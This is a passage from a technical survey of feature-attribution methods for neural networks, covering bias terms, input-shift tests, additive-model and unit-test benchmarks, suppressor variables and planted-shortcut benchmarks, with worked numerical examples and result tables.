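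Srinivas and Fleuret draw the decomposition as one heat map, called FullGrad, by taking the absolute contributions of the pixels and of the biases in each convolutional layer, rescaling them, enlarging them to the size of the image and adding them up. FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, and its scores no longer sum to the output. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than blacking out those scored lowest by Grad-CAM, the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-100, removing the pixels FullGrad scored highest and retraining lowered accuracy the most. Deletion tests have their own problems, which are covered below. When the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, which requires knowing the sign of each contribution, FullGrad did better without the absolute values, but leaving them out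 made it worse on the other two tests.

It is also doubtful that FullGrad works because of the biases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, replaced the bias contributions with those of the hidden units' activations and got better maps. This suggests that the benefit came from combining several layers.

The third option is to build networks without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for these networks, so one gradient calculation replaces the 20 to 300 that Integrated Gradients usually needs. They trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases.

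| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between the two methods with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers, and most became useless. The exceptions were the six without batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's signals and adds an offset. After further training without biases, VGG-16 recovered fully and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its performance. Networks trained with biases therefore rely on them, but image classifiers can learn to work without them. The attributions of the bias-free ResNet-50 were more accurate, but its best heat maps hardly improved, and Grabska-Barwińska concludes that scores need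 not sum to the output to be useful.

The CIFAR-100 result is compatible with all this, because it measures only how much class information the constant carries in a network trained with biases. It does not show whether another network could carry that information elsewhere.

Removing biases may do more harm outside image classification. A bias-free ReLU network must output 0 when every input is 0, and it cannot represent a threshold such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ unless another input supplies the constant. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* shows that the only odd functions (those with $f(-x) = -f(x)$) a two-layer bias-free ReLU network can express are linear. Training a different model also doesn't help a developer who has to explain one already in use.

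### Shifting the input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used the bias term to build a test with a known answer. A model with $w = 2$ and $b = 1$ outputs 3 for the input $x = 1$. If we add 3 to every input and change the bias to −5, the input becomes 4 and the output is still $2 \cdot 4 - 5 = 3$. The two models give the same output for every case and differ only in how the data encode it, so Kindermans and colleagues require the attribution to stay the same.

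| Quantity | $x = 1$, $b = 1$ | $x = 4$, $b = -5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 both times | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved from 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant, reported separately | 1 | −5 |

The last row shows that reporting the constant does not solve the problem, because the split between feature and constant depends on where the scale starts.

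To offset an input shift $m$ in a full network, each first-layer bias must change from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, while everything after the first layer stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a three-layer MNIST network, moving the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and the version of LRP they tested gave different maps. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

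Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zero and passed with a black image, in which every pixel has the lowest value in the dataset. Zero is the black background in the original encoding but the white of the digit after the shift, so a fixed baseline of zero compares the input with black in one case and white in the other. The black image passes because it shifts with the data. It fails when the shift is a checkerboard, which changes some pixels and not others, because a uniform baseline cannot match that pattern. Kindermans and colleagues could also choose what the explanation would show. If a pixel has gradient $g$ and value $x$, a shift of $s/g - x$ gives it the gradient-times-input score $s$, and they used this to try to make the explanation show a hand-drawn cat.

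PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from how inputs and outputs vary together in the data, passed even with the checkerboard, because adding a constant does not affect their covariance. Integrated Gradients would also pass every version if the tester shifted the baseline along with the data, since $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$. It fails when the baseline is not shifted to match, which is an easy mistake to make because software often rescales images before the network receives them. Checking what the baseline looks like in the original units can reveal this mistake.

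Passing this test is weak evidence that a method can be trusted. Guided Backpropagation passes, although its maps of ordinary photographs look much the same after all the network's weights are randomised. The gradient passes because it does not include the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one can change a network's final bias by any amount, which changes all its outputs, without affecting the gradient.

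### Models that are sums of known parts

Larger tests need a formula that still gives each part's contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, use additive models:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

Each part $f_j$ takes a small set of features $D_j$, and its value is the contribution of those features. If a part uses several features, the MatchEffects algorithm adds up the explainer's scores for them before comparing the total with the part's value. For $x_1 + x_2x_3$ at (1,2,3), the scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ should together equal 6. Scores of 3 and 3 pass, and so do 5 and 1. This avoids having to decide how to divide an interaction among its features, which has no single answer, but the test therefore cannot detect a bad division.

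The later version of the study, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), criticises earlier tests that took the coefficients of a linear model as the correct scores for SHAP and LIME. Suppose $f = 2x$, the input is 3 and the average input is 1. The coefficient is 2 and the contribution is 6, but the SHAP value is 4, because SHAP measures the difference from the average output. A test that expects 2 would mark the correct SHAP value as wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average contribution back to SHAP's scores and undo LIME's rescaling of the data.

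They compared SHAP (in its KernelSHAP form), LIME, SHAPR, PDP and MAPLE. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features. PDP averages the model's output over the data with one feature held fixed, and MAPLE fits a local linear model to training cases that a group of decision trees treats as similar. On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best. Some explainers often failed to produce any explanation. SHAP handled 91% of the formulas, but LIME handled only 39%. LIME appeared to improve as features were added only because it had failed to explain the harder formulas.

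The team then trained additive models on real data. Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others were neural versions, which add up small networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explainer's scores and the true contributions, where 0 means the same direction, 1 means unrelated and 2 means opposite. The Boston dataset contains house prices, and the FICO dataset contains credit applications. SHAPR could not handle the categorical features in two of the datasets.

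| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
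| MNIST, neural | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

These errors can hide a model's use of racial data. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents, and the neural model used it to predict prices. MAPLE missed the effect entirely, and LIME recovered only its average. LIME's typical error was about three times the spread (interquartile range) of the true contributions, compared with 0.13 times for SHAP.

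SHAP's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because the ground truth matches its definition. Exact marginal Shapley values separate the parts of an additive model perfectly, and the scores within each part sum to that part's contribution minus its average. SHAP's remaining errors therefore come from estimating the values. LIME's scores are defined differently from the ground truth. If its local line for $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$ were the tangent, $6x - 9$, slope times value would be 18, while the true contribution is 9. The difference is again a constant that belongs to no feature. Some of LIME's error thus arises because it measures something other than contribution, but a user who reads its scores as contributions is still misled.

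### Unit tests for single behaviours

*XAI-Units* tests one behaviour at a time, as software engineers do with unit tests. Each of its tabular tests pairs artificial data with a hand-built network that follows the intended rule exactly. For comparison, it includes an ordinary network trained on the same data, with three hidden layers of 100 units. Most tests use ten features and 1,000 cases. *XAI-Units* calculates the correct attributions by switching inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Every method did well on a plain weighted sum.

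The table shows three of the harder tests. In the cancellation test, one feature can cancel the effect of another, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of another feature. The columns for these two tests show the mean squared error. The discontinuity test uses functions like $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 100$, and measures how much the attribution can change when the input changes slightly. Each cell gives the result for the hand-built network first and the trained network second. DeepLIFT, like Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline, but it passes differences in activation back through the layers. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random feature orders.

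| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 1.9 / 96.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 1.9 / 17.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 1.9 / 17.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| LIME (no penalty) | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 2.0 / 55.2 |

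A small example shows why gradients fail when one feature cancels another. Let $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$, with $x = 1$ and $c = 1$, so that $c$ cancels $x$. The ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero for both features. It is also zero along the whole line from a baseline of (0,0), so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0. These scores sum correctly to the change in output, which is also 0, but they don't show that the output would rise to 1 without $c$. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. In one order, $x$ raises the output to 1 before $c$ cancels it, and in the other the output stays at 0, so $x$ gets a score of 1/2 and $c$ gets −1/2.

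KernelSHAP's poor scores have a different cause, probably poor estimation of the Shapley values. *XAI-Units* attributes the scores to fitting a linear model to a non-linear function, but KernelSHAP's regression yields exact Shapley values for any function if it uses enough samples. Shapley sampling, which estimates the same values, has about a ninth of KernelSHAP's error on the hand-built cancellation network. A bad "SHAP" explanation may therefore result from using too few samples.

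The interaction scores also need careful interpretation. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both account for the full change in output, but only Integrated Gradients matches the benchmark's answer exactly. At least part of the 0.073 may come from a different way of dividing shared credit rather than from an error about the network. The discontinuity test measures stability and has no correct answer to compare against. An attribution that jumps where the function's slope jumps may reflect the slope accurately.

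Two other tests have clearer results. In the first, a feature value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would. Gradient times input multiplies by the feature's value, so it must score any such feature zero. Its error was 11.9, while no other method's exceeded 0.004 on the hand-built network. In the second, some features raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. Every method scored these features correctly except DeepLIFT, whose error was 62.9. DeepLIFT is designed to apply a normalisation step to the class scores, but Captum, a widely used software library, applied it to the probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Without a known answer, the mistake could easily have been mistaken for a property of the network.

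### From hand-built to trained networks

The scores in *XAI-Units* confirm that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones, so a developer who chose a method by its ranking on hand-built networks could choose badly. On the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had three times the error of Shapley sampling on the hand-built network, but slightly less error than Shapley sampling on the trained one. The paper suggests that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer signals vanish completely. On the logical OR test, the error of gradient times input was 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained one.

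With the trained networks, however, an attribution that differs from the benchmark's answer may be the fault of either the method or the network. The answers describe the rule each network was meant to learn, and the network for cancellation, with a mean squared prediction error of 0.160, had not learned its rule exactly. The image tests in *XAI-Units* have the same problem. When the background gave no clue to the class, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape to be recognised for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. We cannot tell from these scores whether the transformer was using the background or the attributions were wrong.

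A test on a language model partly closes the gap. *XAI-Units* fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the most reliable version, removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger word. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 13.5% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a less reliable version, the order was the same but no method exceeded 8%. The trigger is a very simple rule that favours removing single words, but the model is a trained network with about a billion weights, and most of the methods still put less than half of their attribution on the word known to cause the response.

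Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that fails on additive models should not be expected to succeed on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions. This does not always hold, because the gradient methods had better cancellation scores on the trained network. A failure on a known formula still disproves any claim that a method is correct for all models, and it often reveals why the method fails. For example, an inactive ReLU blocks the gradient in large networks as well as small ones. But the small models cannot show how often that happens in the networks people use, or how much it distorts their explanations.

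## Variables that contain only noise but help the model

People can disagree about the correct attribution even for a linear model with two known weights. This happens with suppressor variables, which help the model only by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a physiological marker that indicates it differs between them. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high attribution score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

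### A worked example

Let the signal $s$ and the noise $d$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. A model has to recover $s$ from two features:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. Suppose $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4. With $x_2$ alone, a model can do no better than always guessing 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/5$, with an error of 0.8. Using both features reduces the error to 0, so most of the improvement requires $x_2$.

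When $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the features are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the output is 1. The model's weights are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −2. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. Marginal Shapley values are also the same, because both features average zero. All three methods therefore give $x_2$, which has no information about $s$, a score twice as large in magnitude as the output.

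Conditional Shapley values come out differently. With neither feature, the expected output is 0. If only $x_1 = 3$ is present, the noise accounts for 4/5 of its variance, so the expected value of $x_2$ is 2.4 and the expected output is $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$. If only $x_2 = 2$ is present, the expected value of $x_1$ is also 2, and the expected output is 0. With both features the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

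$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(0.6 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 0.8, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 0.6)\big] = 0.2$$

The noise variable contributes nothing when it is added first and 0.4 when it is added second. Once $x_1$ is known to be 3, a larger $d$ means a smaller $s$, so $x_2$ becomes informative. In causal inference, $x_1$ is called a collider because $s$ and $d$ both feed into it, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon. The noise variable can even score higher than $x_1$. If $s = 1$ and $d = -4$, the estimate from $x_1 = -3$ alone is −0.6, and adding $x_2$ corrects it to 1, so the noise variable scores 0.8 and $x_1$ scores 0.2.

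Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a different score in 2014, for models that read brain recordings. Their "pattern" is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. For a linear model with weights $w$, it equals the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by $w$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

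The variance of $x_1$ is $1 + 4 = 5$, and the other three entries are the variance of $d$. The noise variable scores 0 because the output is $s$, which does not vary with $d$. Unlike the other scores, the pattern is the same for every input.

This problem arises naturally in brain imaging. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that a linear decoder gives a negative weight to an uninformative voxel (a small volume of the brain) to cancel noise. A map of the weights would then mark a region that has nothing to do with the task.

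### Which methods score the noise variable

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a classification version of the example. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, $x_1$ is the label plus noise, and $x_2$ is noise only. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier has weights

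$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to unit length. If the noise in $x_1$ has three times the standard deviation of the noise in $x_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the top-scoring features therefore does not solve the problem.

The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP give $x_2$ a non-zero score whenever $c$ is not zero. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the error grows, does too. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would change the decision, also involve $x_2$. In the worked example, the nearest input with an output of 0 is (2.5, 2.5), so the explanation includes raising $x_2$ by 0.5. That would change the model's output but not the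 signal.

The pattern gives $x_2$ a score of exactly zero, as do FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature, and PatternAttribution, which passed the input-shift test. All three use the covariances of the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method that uses only the model cannot do the same. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and both informative, a model could have the same weights of 1 and −1, and a nonzero score for $x_2$ would then be correct.

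Whether a noise variable scores zero also depends on how the score is calculated. Shapley values can divide up $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the model explains. In the worked example, $R^2$ is 0.2 for a model trained on $x_1$, 0 for one trained on $x_2$ and 1 for one trained on both, so $x_2$ receives $\frac12(0 + 0.8) = 0.4$. A common shortcut is to train only the full model and multiply each standardised weight by the feature's correlation with the label. This gives $x_2$ a score of zero, because its correlation with the label is zero.

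The two-variable study covers only linear models with Gaussian noise. Wilming and colleagues also expect suppressors in real data to have some relation to the label, and it isn't clear what score would be correct for those.

### Images with known signal pixels

The linear benchmark by Wilming and colleagues extends the example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image is the sum of three parts: a signal pattern that depends on the class, a distractor pattern of random strength, and correlated noise. The signal is in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor is in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Only pixels with signal count as important, so any score in the right half of the image is an error. The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that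 a random important pixel scores higher than a random unimportant one, which is 0.5 by chance.

At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. The pattern, FIRM, PatternAttribution and a related method called PatternNet came close to an AUROC of 1. LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at about 0.6, with SHAP and LRP in between. The permutation measures and LRP gave less importance to the lower left, which has signal and no distractor, than to the upper right, which has no signal. This is wrong by the benchmark's standard, but it would be expected if the classifier uses the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left.

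The benchmark favours the pattern because its correct answer is the non-zero entries in the signal pattern, which is what the method estimates. For these data, FIRM is the same method with rescaled features. PatternNet and PatternAttribution recovered the structure of the dataset well but revealed little about individual predictions. Their maps for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map.

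Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested whether the problem persists in non-linear tasks. They made datasets of 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, that contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **LIN:** A T-shape in the upper left marks one class, and an L-shape in the lower right marks the other. The shape is added to the background.
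- **MULT:** The shapes and positions are the same, but the background is multiplied by the shape's pattern.
- **RIGID:** The shape can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** Both shapes always appear. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one darker.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. In smoothed noise, nearby pixels vary together, so the pixels beside a shape carry information about the noise inside it and act as suppressors. The classifiers appear to have used this information. On LIN, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy with smoothed noise and a signal weight of 0.02, but only 89.7% with white noise, even though the signal weight was higher, at 0.03.

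Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They also included four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers and the image itself. One measure is the share of total attribution that falls inside the shape. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move to match the shape.

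Scores were lower with smoothed noise than with white noise in most settings, and no method was best throughout. On RIGID and XOR with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on XOR, where the shapes stay in place, but did worse when the shapes moved.

Losing to a filter that has no access to the model counts against the attribution methods, but the images made the filter's task easy because a smooth background has few edges and the shapes have sharp ones. Clark and colleagues advise caution about RIGID, where they had to make the shapes very prominent before the networks could learn the task. The drop from white to smoothed noise is also ambiguous. If a network subtracts the neighbouring background, it depends on pixels outside the shape, and a method that correctly reports this dependence scores lower. The measures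 allow for a network that uses only part of the shape, but they penalise any attribution outside it. The same group has built benchmarks on the same principle for text (GECOBench) and for brain scans, both covered below.

### The dispute over the correct score

Haufe and colleagues call scores for suppressors false positives. They propose a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically related to the label. They argue that people rely on this property when they use attributions. For example, a doctor checking whether a diagnosis rests on sensible evidence may reject a good model because its attributions highlight an unrelated variable. A scientist looking for causes of a disease may pursue a variable unrelated to it.

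They also question whether the model in such an example "uses" the noise variable. The output $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$, so if $d$ changes in the world, both features change by the same amount and the output stays the same. A hiring model could likewise give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its effect from another feature. A high score for sex would then reflect that correction, but discrimination could produce the same score.

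The opposing argument is that a faithful attribution must give $x_2$ a nonzero score because the model's output depends on it. If $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ rises from 2 to 3, the output falls from 1 to 0. A developer also needs to know about this dependence. Suppose the sensor that measures $x_2$ breaks and returns unrelated noise with the same variance. The model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 8, while always guessing 0 would give an error of 1. An explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero would hide this risk.

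The first side judges an explanation by whether it is true to the data, and the second by whether it is true to the model. Each is right about its own question, so no further experiment on the model could settle the disagreement. This matters in practice because users rarely say which question they are asking.

A similar debate concerns the two versions of the Shapley value. As Sarpong and Commey report, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal version tests the model on inputs that never occur, which inflates the scores of strongly correlated features. The scores of 3 and −2 illustrate this objection because they depend on the output for $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, a combination that requires a signal three standard deviations above its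 mean.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application. For gene expression in a blood cancer, for example, the conditional version identified more of the true underlying variables, according to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023). But the conditional version, though "true to the data", does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because it still gives the noise variable a score of 0.2. The difference is clearer with a second, worse model, $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the same case as before, with the pattern divided by the variance of the output.

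| Score | $f = x_1 - x_2$ | $f = x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and −2 | 3 and 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 and 1 |
| Pattern | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.8 |
| Covariance with $s$ itself | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Gradient times input reflects the model and gives $x_2$ zero only when the model ignores it. The covariance with $s$ reflects the data, so it is the same for both models. The other two scores don't consistently reflect either one. For the second model, the pattern gives $x_2$ a score of 0.8 because the model's output still contains the noise, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the signal and the model doesn't use it. The pattern therefore gives a suppressor zero only if the model has already cancelled the noise. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial for brain researchers, accordingly warns that patterns from decoders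 with low performance need cautious interpretation.

Data truth has its own problem with features that matter only in combination. In the XOR task, each shape is equally often bright and dark in both classes, so no single pixel is related to the class. The statistical association property would rule out both shapes if it were applied one feature at a time. *XAI-TRIS* counts them as important because its definition also includes features that are associated with the label by construction. But if features can count as important for the information they provide together, $x_2$ does too, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine $s$. *cc-Shapley* argues that measuring importance therefore requires knowledge of the causal structure. In the XOR images, the class determines the shapes, whereas $s$ and $x_2$ are connected only through their shared effect on $x_1$. Users rarely know the causal structure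 of real data.

Such variables also complicate the search for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of watermarked images, notes that a watermark can get a high score just because it helps the model remove unwanted variation, without the model using it to predict the class. A developer can check, without an explainer, whether the highlighted feature is related to the label in the training data. If it is not, the feature may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the developer cannot tell which from the score.

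### PatternLocal

The original pattern gives one set of scores for a whole linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt it to single predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

1. Represent the input in a simpler form if necessary, for example by grouping pixels into regions.
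2. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ around the input, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method.
3. Take real training examples and weight them by their closeness to the input.
4. Calculate the linear model's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$ for each example, and score each feature by its weighted covariance with $\tilde y$.

With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ to keep the estimates stable, the scores are

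$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ and not the true label because the label would explain the task instead of the model.

The example used to illustrate PatternLocal has inputs $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor, a variable that contains only noise but lets the model remove that noise from the other inputs. The gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP all give $x_3$ substantial scores, while PatternLocal gives it almost none.

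The proof for this example uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Weighting the examples by closeness changes those covariances, and a more local explanation removes less of the suppressor. In the earlier example with $f = x_1 - x_2$, suppose the weights follow a Gaussian curve around the input and there is no penalty. If the curve has a standard deviation of 10, the scores are 0.96 and −0.04, so the correction works. With a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.56 and −0.44, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they approach 0.5 and −0.5, which are proportional to the original weights.

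On *XAI-TRIS* images with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID, except that with smoothed noise on RIGID it matched the edge filters or did worse. In a further experiment on XOR images, as the background changed gradually from white noise to smoothed noise, the other methods deteriorated while PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that its advantage comes from handling suppressors.

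The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. PatternLocal and LIME scored regions of the image, and the other methods scored single pixels. The table shows the earth mover's distance to the true lesions and the share of the attribution that fell outside them, first for all scores and then for scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside, above 0.9 |
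|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

Across all scores, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge filter. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only the high scores, since users often look only at the most important regions. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients still placed more of its attribution on the lesions on average, with very large differences between images.

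The tuning is a more serious limitation. For each dataset, the team tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose explanations came closest to the true answer on validation images. They tuned LIME and Integrated Gradients the same way, but several competitors had no settings to tune. A user with real data has no true answer to tune against, and whether the correction works can depend on the choice of neighbourhood. PatternLocal also needs training examples near each input that are aligned with one another, a condition that standardised medical scans meet better than ordinary photographs.

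### Attributions read as facts about the data

Many researchers who use attributions do not distinguish between the model and the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that relied on SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated the scores as evidence of how the features really relate to the outcome, for example by claiming that a variable with positive SHAP values promotes the outcome. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

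To find out how often such claims would be right, the team generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases from known formulas, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of non-linear and interaction terms. They trained the best model they could find on each dataset. They then checked whether a feature's score moved in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changed, and whether the explainer ranked the features in the same order for the trained model as for the true formula.

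Both explainers did well on average, but on the worst datasets the rank correlation for SHAP fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing. More accurate models had more reliable explanations, but accuracy alone did not guarantee a reliable explanation. The team took ten models for each dataset with accuracies within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. Correlation between features did more to make explanations unreliable than any other property of the data.

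The more closely the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed, the closer the rankings were to the truth, so low agreement is a useful warning sign. The correlation across datasets was 0.792 for SHAP and 0.695 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the rankings, with correlations of 0.088 and 0.023. Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to whether the direction of effects was right (0.326 for SHAP and 0.217 for LIME). Wang and colleagues recommend using explainers to propose hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means, as a study of restaurant survival did when it followed SHAP with an estimate of causal effects.

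However, agreement between models would not expose a suppressor. In the worked example, no model can get its error below 0.8 without using $x_2$, so $x_2$ would get a large score in all of the most accurate models. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they generated the outcome from the features and treated the generating formula as the truth. By that standard, the negative score of $x_2$ is correct, because $s = x_1 - x_2$ falls when $x_2$ rises and $x_1$ stays fixed. But someone who lowered $x_2$ would not raise $s$, because $x_2$ only records the noise.

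## Planted shortcuts: whether attributions reveal a feature the model wrongly relies on

A developer looking for shortcuts hopes that if a network relies on a watermark, the heat map will highlight the watermark. Nobody can check this on an ordinary dataset, because its shortcuts are unknown, so testers plant one. They alter the training images, and sometimes the labels, so that a chosen feature predicts the label. After training a network on these images, they confirm that it relies on the feature and then check whether the attributions highlight it. This gives them a known answer for a full-size trained network, which handcrafted models cannot provide. Confirming the reliance is the difficult step, because a network may not use a feature even when it could.

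### Objects in scenes and animals on backgrounds

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark that compares a feature's importance between networks rather than trying to establish exactly how important it is. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for every pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

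They checked both by removing parts of the images. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network fell to 9.8%. The object therefore matters much more to the first network than to the second. BAM has three measures based on this kind of knowledge:

- **Model contrast score:** the object's average attribution in the object network minus its average in the scene network.
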